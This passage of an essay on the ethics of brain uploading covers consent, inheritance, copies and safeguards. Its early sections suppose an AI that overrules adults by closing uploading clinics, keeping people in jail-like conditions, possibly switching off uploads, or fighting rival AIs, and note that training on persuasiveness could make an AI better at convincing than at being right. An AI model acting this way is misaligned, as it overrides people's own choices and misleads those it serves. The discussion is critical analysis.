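Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, worries about that reasoning. He argues that AIs may become very good at engineering and persuasion before they become good at philosophy. They might then act on a philosophical mistake, or persuade people to, so widely that nobody could reverse the effects. On this view, researchers should learn how to make AIs competent at philosophy before giving them that much power.

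An AI could test every theory of identity against thousands of imaginary cases and find contradictions that human philosophers had missed. This approach suits the problem of uploading well, because progress on it can come only from arguments.

However, it would be hard to tell whether the AI had become competent, because nobody can test a theory of identity the way engineers test a new bridge by putting weight on it. If people trained the AI by rewarding the arguments they found most convincing, it might become better at convincing them than at being right.

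One partial check would be to train an AI without some of the philosophical literature and see whether it could rediscover, for example, the contradiction in the simple memory theory of identity. Success would be encouraging, although finding a known mistake is easier than answering an open question.

Philosophy could also make an AI less reliable. Turchin and Denkenberger, citing Dai, use the term "philosophical landmines" for ideas that might cause an AI to stop working, get stuck in a loop or become dangerous. For example, an AI might reason that no facts could prove a goal is worth pursuing, decide that its own goals were arbitrary, and halt. They point out that if an AI controlled everything, whatever it ran would stop when it did. That would include every person if the whole population lived on its computers.

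A competent AI might also conclude that Parfit was right and that there is no further fact about whether the upload is Oskar. The instruction to keep Oskar alive would then have no definite meaning once he entered the scanner. The AI could explain this, but people would still have to tell it how much they cared about having a psychologically continuous successor.

### An AI that forbids uploading

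Suppose that people do survive uploading, but the AI is an animalist and therefore believes that every uploading clinic is killing its patients. Because its goal is still to keep everyone alive, it closes the clinics, blocks research that might lead to new ones, and treats anyone who asks to upload as suicidal.

Turchin and Denkenberger mention an AI that keeps people in jail-like conditions to protect them from injury. An AI that wrongly believed uploading kills people would have a similar reason to keep them away from scanners. It would do its best to cure diseases, but if it couldn't stop ageing, about 6.2 billion people would die over a century at the present rate, including many whom uploading could have saved.

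The AI would see the deaths, so this failure is in one respect easier to notice than mass uploading. But it would attribute them to old age, because the deaths themselves would not show that these people could have survived in a computer. If some people had uploaded before the ban, they would insist that they were still alive, and the AI would think they were sincere but mistaken. It might even switch them off because it considered them copies of dead people. That would be wrong even if they were copies, because they would still be conscious people.

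A consent rule would help here too, if it also stopped the AI from overruling adults who chose to upload. Human review would be more useful than after a mass uploading, because biological people would still be around to change the policy. But they could save only people who were still alive or whose brains had been preserved.

Giving different AIs different theories of identity would avoid risking everyone on one theory, but it could lead to conflict. Turchin and Denkenberger think that two AIs that both wanted people to be happy might go to war over how to achieve it. An AI that thought uploading was murder would have a strong reason to attack one that was uploading a city. The other AI would have an equally strong reason to resist, because it would think that stopping the uploading would leave the city's people to die.

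## Consent, originals and safeguards in brain emulation

Both of those AIs would do less harm if they had to let each person decide. But consent means little unless people know what they are agreeing to, and the clinic that offers Oskar's daughter a thousand years of life can't tell her whether she would live to see any of them.

### What a clinic could honestly say

If a heart surgeon has operated on 1,000 people and 30 have died, he can tell the next patient that the risk of death is about 3%. A clinic that has scanned 1,000 people and made 990 accurate uploads can report that figure too. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene argue that tests of how well an emulation functions should guide decisions about how much detail to include. Patients could also use the results. But the clinic can't say how many of the 1,000 people died,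 because the number is about ten if an accurate, conscious copy is the same person and 1,000 if it never is.

Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, an article about the philosopher Anders Sandberg's work on emulation, compares a destructive scan to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. But people can validly consent to unknown risks. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) uses as one model the first trials of animal organs in human patients, who had to volunteer and understand the known risks. Doctors could learn from each of those patients and warn the next one, but even the millionth person to upload would learn nothing from earlier cases about whether people survive it.

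Oskar's daughter could still make an informed choice if the clinic told her what it doesn't know. It would have to state on its consent form that experts disagree about whether any patient has ever survived, and that the uploads' own opinions are not evidence. The clinic should also check that she can tell an accuracy rate from a survival rate, because "99% successful" could be read as either.

Feygin and colleagues would ask volunteers to prove that they understood the whole consent form. Shortlisted volunteers would then live with the researchers for as long as the project could afford, partly so that anyone with doubts could drop out in time. Yet Feygin and colleagues describe the benefit to the first volunteer as a form of immortality, and admit only in their conclusion that the volunteer's self may not end up in the computer. A consent form that mentioned immortality but not this uncertainty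 would be misleading.

Official approval could mislead patients in a similar way. Regulators sometimes approve a drug because it improves a *surrogate* measure, such as blood pressure, without waiting to see whether it prevents strokes. McKenzie and colleagues asked their 22 practitioners when a regulator in a large country would first approve a brain preservation procedure based on a surrogate, such as intact wiring. Eight didn't know, five said between 2060 and 2100, and only three expected it by 2040. Doctors trust blood pressure because long trials have linked it to strokes. Nobody could run a trial linking intact wiring to survival as an upload, so a regulator could vouch only for the wiring.

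### Children, dying patients and people who need the work

Parents may agree to a dangerous operation if their child needs it. By that standard, they couldn't agree to have a healthy ten-year-old scanned, because she might lose seventy years of life and would lose little by waiting until she could decide for herself. A dying child can't wait, and if nobody may choose for her, she will die even if uploading would have saved her.

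IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically* suggests that an ethics committee could consent on behalf of a digital mind that doesn't exist yet, as long as the committee puts that mind's interests before the success of the experiment. This might protect the upload, but a committee that asked only whether the upload would have a good life could approve a scan that killed the child, so someone else would have to represent her.

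Dying adults have much less to lose, but they may judge the risk poorly. Patients in medical trials often believe that an experimental drug is meant to cure them, even after doctors explain that it is a test. A frightened man with a month to live might similarly think only about the chance to live a thousand years. A doctor with no connection to the clinic could check that he understood the disagreement over whether the upload would be him or a copy. It would be unreasonable to conclude that he can't consent at all, since the gamble makes more sense for him than for almost anyone else.

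Economic pressure is harder to deal with. Suppose an accountant has lost her job to faster minds and can either upload or live on very little. Her lack of good options doesn't by itself make her consent invalid, because a dying man who uploads has no good options either. But a government could give her a decent income, whereas nobody can give him another forty years. Uploading is meaningfully voluntary only if people who refuse can still live tolerably.

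She would also have to trust whoever ran the computer. Marinotti and Lubin (2021) warn about contracts of adhesion, the standard terms that a customer can only accept or reject, and expect the power of technology companies to make the problem worse, even after a customer's physical death. Unlike a phone customer who dislikes new terms, an upload can't leave if the company owns the only machine that runs her mind. Before the scan, she would therefore need a right to move elsewhere and a plan for the company's bankruptcy.

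### Whether the upload can agree afterwards

A hospital might scan an unconscious man without having asked him, and the upload might be delighted. If the upload is the same man, his approval counts for something, although the hospital still made a decision that was his to make. If the upload is a new person, he is approving of somebody else's death, and benefiting from that death doesn't give him the authority to excuse it. He would be just as delighted in either case, so the hospital can't use his approval to justify the scan.

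An upload's complaints are different. If he finds his new life unbearable, he can object on his own behalf, whoever he is.

Feygin and colleagues ask whether an upload must carry out a contract that only the original signed. If the upload is the same person as the original, he did sign it, but if he is a new person, making him work under it is forced labour. A company shouldn't be able to hold an upload to the original's ten-year work contract while denying that he owns the original's house.

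### Who is dead and who gets the house

Under the German Civil Code, a human being's legal capacity begins at birth. The Thai code has a similar rule and adds that personality ends with death. Deibel and Deibel (2025), in *Forgotten Boundaries in Law*, argue that modern private law depends on a myth of the "natural person". Uploading would make that idea much harder to sustain. On an ordinary reading of such codes, Oskar is dead because his brain has been sliced, and his upload is not a legal person because it was never born.

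According to *Cryopreservation and the death of legal personhood*, people in cryonic storage already cause problems for private law's concept of a person. Uploads would cause more because they could argue in court. Marinotti and Lubin discuss how the law could deny uploads personhood even if they were as conscious and capable as living people. IEET's *The Right to be Uploaded* describes two possible statuses for uploads, as workers in places that might kill a human or as human persons. If uploads are conscious, the first could amount to slavery.

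Courts could protect uploads without deciding whether they are the original people. If a man named Oskar were uploaded, a court could look at what the upload is like now to decide whether anyone may torture, sell or delete it. The court would need to consider the upload's relation to Oskar when deciding whether it can claim his house and pension.

If the law treats the upload as Oskar, his daughter may have to wait a thousand years for her inheritance. If it treats Oskar as dead, she inherits the house and the upload owns nothing, even though it remembers paying the mortgage for decades. Oskar could prevent the dispute by making a will that divides his property between them. This would be sensible whichever theory of identity is true, provided that uploads can own things.

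According to Live Science, Sandberg asks whether copies should start with equal shares of the original's property, and whether inactive backups should count. If Oskar's house is worth €300,000, the uploads in Tampere and Porto would get €150,000 each. If ten inactive backups also counted, each share would fall to €25,000, and a technician could reduce the Tampere upload's share further by saving more backups. The law could prevent this by fixing the shares on the day of the first upload and requiring any upload who agrees to a later copy to provide for it out of his own share.

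Somebody would also have to control the scan. Gizmodo notes that people might make illegal copies of digital minds and fight over who owns brain scans. Inheritance law may be a poor guide to who should have control. The University of Birmingham's *Who owns our digital afterlife?* describes research in which most people were willing to give others some access to their digital accounts after death, but wanted it to go to people they trusted, who were not necessarily their heirs. That preference seems even more reasonable for a file that somebody could use to start another Oskar.

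### Whether society decides who someone is

Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human*, think social practices like these help determine personal identity. They separate two questions. The third-person question, which Oskar's family might ask, is whether everyone should give the upload Oskar's roles, rights and duties. The first-person question, which Oskar asks before the scan, is whether *he* will go on existing.

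Their answer to the third-person question is persuasive. A wristwatch would still be a wristwatch if the society that made it collapsed, but nobody can be prime minister unless people accept the procedure that puts someone in office. Being a homeowner or a husband is more like being prime minister, so if everybody treats the upload as the owner of Oskar's house, the upload owns it.

On the first-person question, they argue that a person's identity consists partly of memories held by other people. Scott Bolzan lost access to all his memories, but people who knew him helped him a great deal, and he could take up his old identity again. Another man with amnesia, who became known as Benjaman Kyle, had nobody to help him and had to form a new identity.

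Bamford and Danaher's main example is the Dalai Lama. In 1937, Tibetan Buddhists recognised a two-year-old boy as the reincarnation of the thirteenth Dalai Lama. The thirteenth's disciples brought him up in the role, and he came to think of himself as continuing the same line. Bamford and Danaher want to show that a community can make a transfer of identity work by believing in it. They say they are not defending reincarnation, and that the reasons for the identification look spurious at first to outsiders like themselves.

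The example may support the opposite conclusion about survival. If reincarnation doesn't happen, then a whole society, including the man himself, can sincerely treat a new person as an earlier one. A belief in uploading could become an established custom in the same way and still be mistaken. Of the two authors, Bamford thinks there is no truth about identity beyond what people believe, while Danaher suspects that the social account leaves something out.

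Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, compares the question of identity to fatherhood. Before anyone knew about genes, a careful thinker in some societies might have said that a child's father was the man who acted as the father and whom others accepted as such. The discovery of DNA revealed a genetic fact that many families and courts came to care about, though people can still reasonably say that the role matters more. Kent thinks that a future theory of consciousness could reveal something similar about identity, for example that a person can have only one successor, or that an ordinary computer can't preserve anyone's identity. He grants that no such discovery could logically refute the other definitions of identity. Still, a society that let uploads keep their pensions would be unwise to treat this as proof that patients survive.

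### Killing the original and deleting a copy

Suppose the scan leaves Oskar unharmed, and when he wakes up the clinic shows him a form in which he agreed to die once the upload was running. The existence of a copy doesn't give anyone permission to kill him, even if killing him would have the same result as a destructive scan, one upload and no original. Oskar is awake, he has had an hour of experiences that the upload lacks, and he can change his mind. Most of the main theories of identity say that the man on the table is Oskar, and the branching view says that he is one of the two people who continue Oskar. Even on the odd theory that a rival copy makes him a new person, he is a living person. If he still wants to die, the clinic should treat his request like any other request for assisted death.

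If a clinic scanned someone harmlessly and then kept him unconscious until he died, it would avoid an argument with him, but the killing would be no easier to justify. The clinic couldn't claim, as one with a destructive scanner could, that it had no other way to make the upload.

Whether someone may delete an upload while copies remain depends partly on what a repeated life is worth. Kent imagines Alice, a terminally ill woman of 21 whose disease has not affected her brain. Researchers can either scan her and run her life *N* times in a sealed virtual world, with every run identical, or scan *N* different patients and run each of them once. If every life is worth *V*, both choices are worth *N* × *V*, and repeating Alice is probably cheaper because it takes only one scan.

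Kent doubts that the two choices are equally good. On the view he calls *replication futility*, running Alice's life again adds no value. On a weaker view, *replication inferiority*, *N* identical lives are worth less than *N* different ones. He finds it hard to dismiss the intuition that creating a billion identical Alices would be less good than creating a billion different individuals. He argues that tiny differences between the Alices, such as a speck in one Alice's vision that is briefly the wrong shade, shouldn't change this.

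Replication futility does not justify deleting every Alice except one, because it is a claim about the value of creating lives. Parents who see no point in having a second child are still forbidden to kill the one they have. The claim also applies only to copies that stay almost exactly alike, and the uploads in Tampere and Porto would start to differ as soon as they talked to different people.

In the Live Science article, Sandberg says that emulations could have "partial deaths", in which an upload is destroyed and then restored from a backup without his latest memories. The upload would lose at least those memories, and perhaps his life, so nobody should delete him without his consent just because a backup exists.

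In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) describe what could happen without such a rule. In their story, a company repeatedly resets an emulation called Emma to whichever earlier state is most productive. For office work, the best state is one in which she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday. The company also makes copies of her that last only long enough to solve one part of a problem. Emma started as an average of thousands of people's brain scans, so she isn't an upload of anybody, and none of the volunteers' consent forms could justify what happens to her.

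### Which safeguards help on which theories

The table shows how five proposed safeguards would work under two groups of theories: those in which a person cannot survive without their own brain or body, and those in which an accurate copy is enough for survival.

| Safeguard | If people need their own brain or body | If an accurate copy is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Non-destructive scanning first | Protects the original completely | Usually costs nothing and improves the scans |
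| Keeping originals alive or preserved | Works if they stay alive, or if doctors can revive the same brain | Provides a spare |
| Destructive uploading only near death | Reduces the loss from decades to weeks | Some people die or decline before the scan |
| A slow, voluntary rollout | Fewer people die before the arguments improve | Some people die while they wait |
| No decisions for others | Saves those who refuse | Loses those who refuse, and those who can't choose |

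Non-destructive scanning has the fewest drawbacks, but nobody can yet do it in enough detail. It would make testing much easier, because researchers could ask a person and their upload separately about a childhood summer that nobody else remembers. *Whole Brain Emulation* (2014) argues that whether a procedure preserves identity is a separate question from whether it destroys the brain. A thousand harmless scans would therefore show that the scanner was accurate, but give no reason to think that anyone would survive a destructive scan. A harmless scan is more dangerous than a destructive one only if the strict psychological theory is right that a person ceases to exist as soon as a rival copy starts.

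Keeping the original alive protects him only until he dies of something else, and then his family faces the same question again. Preserving his brain offers limited protection, because present methods can't scan a brain and leave it intact. Storing the brain unscanned keeps more possibilities open, but most of McKenzie and colleagues' respondents thought reversible preservation of a whole mammal was decades away. A healthy person who chose preservation would also give up the rest of an ordinary life.

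Limiting the procedure to people near death protects more people than it harms, but when the procedure may start also matters a great deal. Preservation teams now have to wait for legal death, although they sometimes start earlier for pets. McKenzie and colleagues asked when it would become impossible to trace at least 95% of the connections in a brain that had been cooled promptly. Most respondents' middle estimates fell between three hours and five days after the heart stopped. Waiting for legal death might therefore do a patient little harm if the team is already at the bedside, but a great deal if it arrives the next day.

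A slow rollout would reveal other mistakes, though it can't reveal a mistake about identity. Sandberg points out that early scans may produce brain-damaged emulations, which researchers would have a duty to look after and might not be allowed to switch off. Researchers would probably emulate animals first, and Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes judging the treatment of a virtual animal by analogy with a real one. If pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, researchers should assume that doing the same to an emulated mouse is cruel too, and give the emulation virtual painkillers.

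If Bamford and Danaher are right that identity depends on acceptance, a slow rollout might also help preserve identity, because it would give people time to accept uploads as the same people. Bamford and Danaher expect acceptance to come more easily when the change is gradual, leaves no long gap and gives the upload a familiar body. But if identity doesn't depend on acceptance, those features could just make a fatal procedure look more like survival.

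The rule against deciding for others is useful under every theory of personal identity, and most useful if Hayworth is right that people must choose which self to identify with. Someone who expects to develop dementia could record her wishes while she is well. A sensible exception for a dying child would let her parents and an independent guardian agree to a scan once no other treatment could save her.

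### Who should go first

Feygin and colleagues want the first person uploaded to be exceptionally kind, because they expect an emulation to become superintelligent. They compare the selection to choosing a god. They would recruit worldwide, accept people aged 21 to 65, and look for volunteers who are contented, compassionate and not much interested in power. They would exclude anyone with a serious brain injury, dementia, certain psychiatric diagnoses or a conviction for violence. Staff and their relatives couldn't apply, because they might feel obliged to volunteer. The Human Genome Project barred laboratory staff from donating DNA for a similar reason. Ideally, Feygin and colleagues would upload several AI safety researchers at once, so that one bad result would do less damage.

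An accurate copy of one brain doesn't automatically lead to superintelligence, but a company could copy it thousands of times, so it makes sense to choose carefully whom to scan. The best candidate for everyone else may be the worst from the patient's point of view, since a happy, healthy researcher of thirty-five has about as much to lose as anyone could if the scan destroys the brain. Feygin and colleagues instead assume that the volunteer survives the scan, and plan to support him for the rest of his life.

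A dying patient with an undamaged brain, like Kent's Alice, could meet both requirements. It would be better still if her reasons for volunteering didn't depend on surviving. The people who gave DNA to the Human Genome Project, for example, did it to help others and got no medical or financial benefit. If a patient said, "I doubt it will be me, but I'd like her to have the chance", her consent would be unusually secure because it wouldn't rely on any theory of identity. She should also decide beforehand how many copies of her anyone may run.

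### The case against strict rules

Some philosophers would say that it is much too early to write rules. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, argues that unrealistic scenarios are hard to justify in applied ethics and can do harm by diverting attention from real patients. That is a fair warning about deciding how uploads should vote, but it applies less to brain preservation, which companies already sell. Bradley and Saad see an advantage in starting early, because nobody yet makes money from emulations and so nobody has a reason to ignore their interests.

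A more serious objection is that caution could kill people. In *Vitrifying the Connectomic Self*, Hayworth (2018) urges doctors to develop fixation combined with cold storage into a reliable procedure for terminal patients. If uploading works, a government that bans this procedure until experts agree about personal identity will deny patients a treatment that would have saved them, and the ban could last forever.

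A ban would also rest on a contested theory. If a legislature called destructive uploading homicide because each of us is an organism, it would impose animalism on people who had thought hard about it and disagreed. Many countries let adults act on their own beliefs even when they may die as a result, for example by refusing a blood transfusion on religious grounds. Uploading differs in that the clinic has to destroy a brain, while doctors who respect a refusal only withhold treatment. But a law that allowed all uploading would not be neutral either. If uploading kills people, the law would let companies kill healthy customers and sell the procedure as medicine.

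The case for permitting fatal brain scans is strongest in countries where assisted dying is already legal. A lethal drug would end a patient's life on any theory of personal identity, while a scan would give her some chance of living on. Unless the upload's life was likely to be bad, it would be hard to justify allowing the death but forbidding the scan. However, the hope of waking up in a computer could lead people to choose death when they would otherwise have gone on living. A law could reduce this risk by requiring independent doctors to approve the assisted death before anyone mentions the scanner to the patient.
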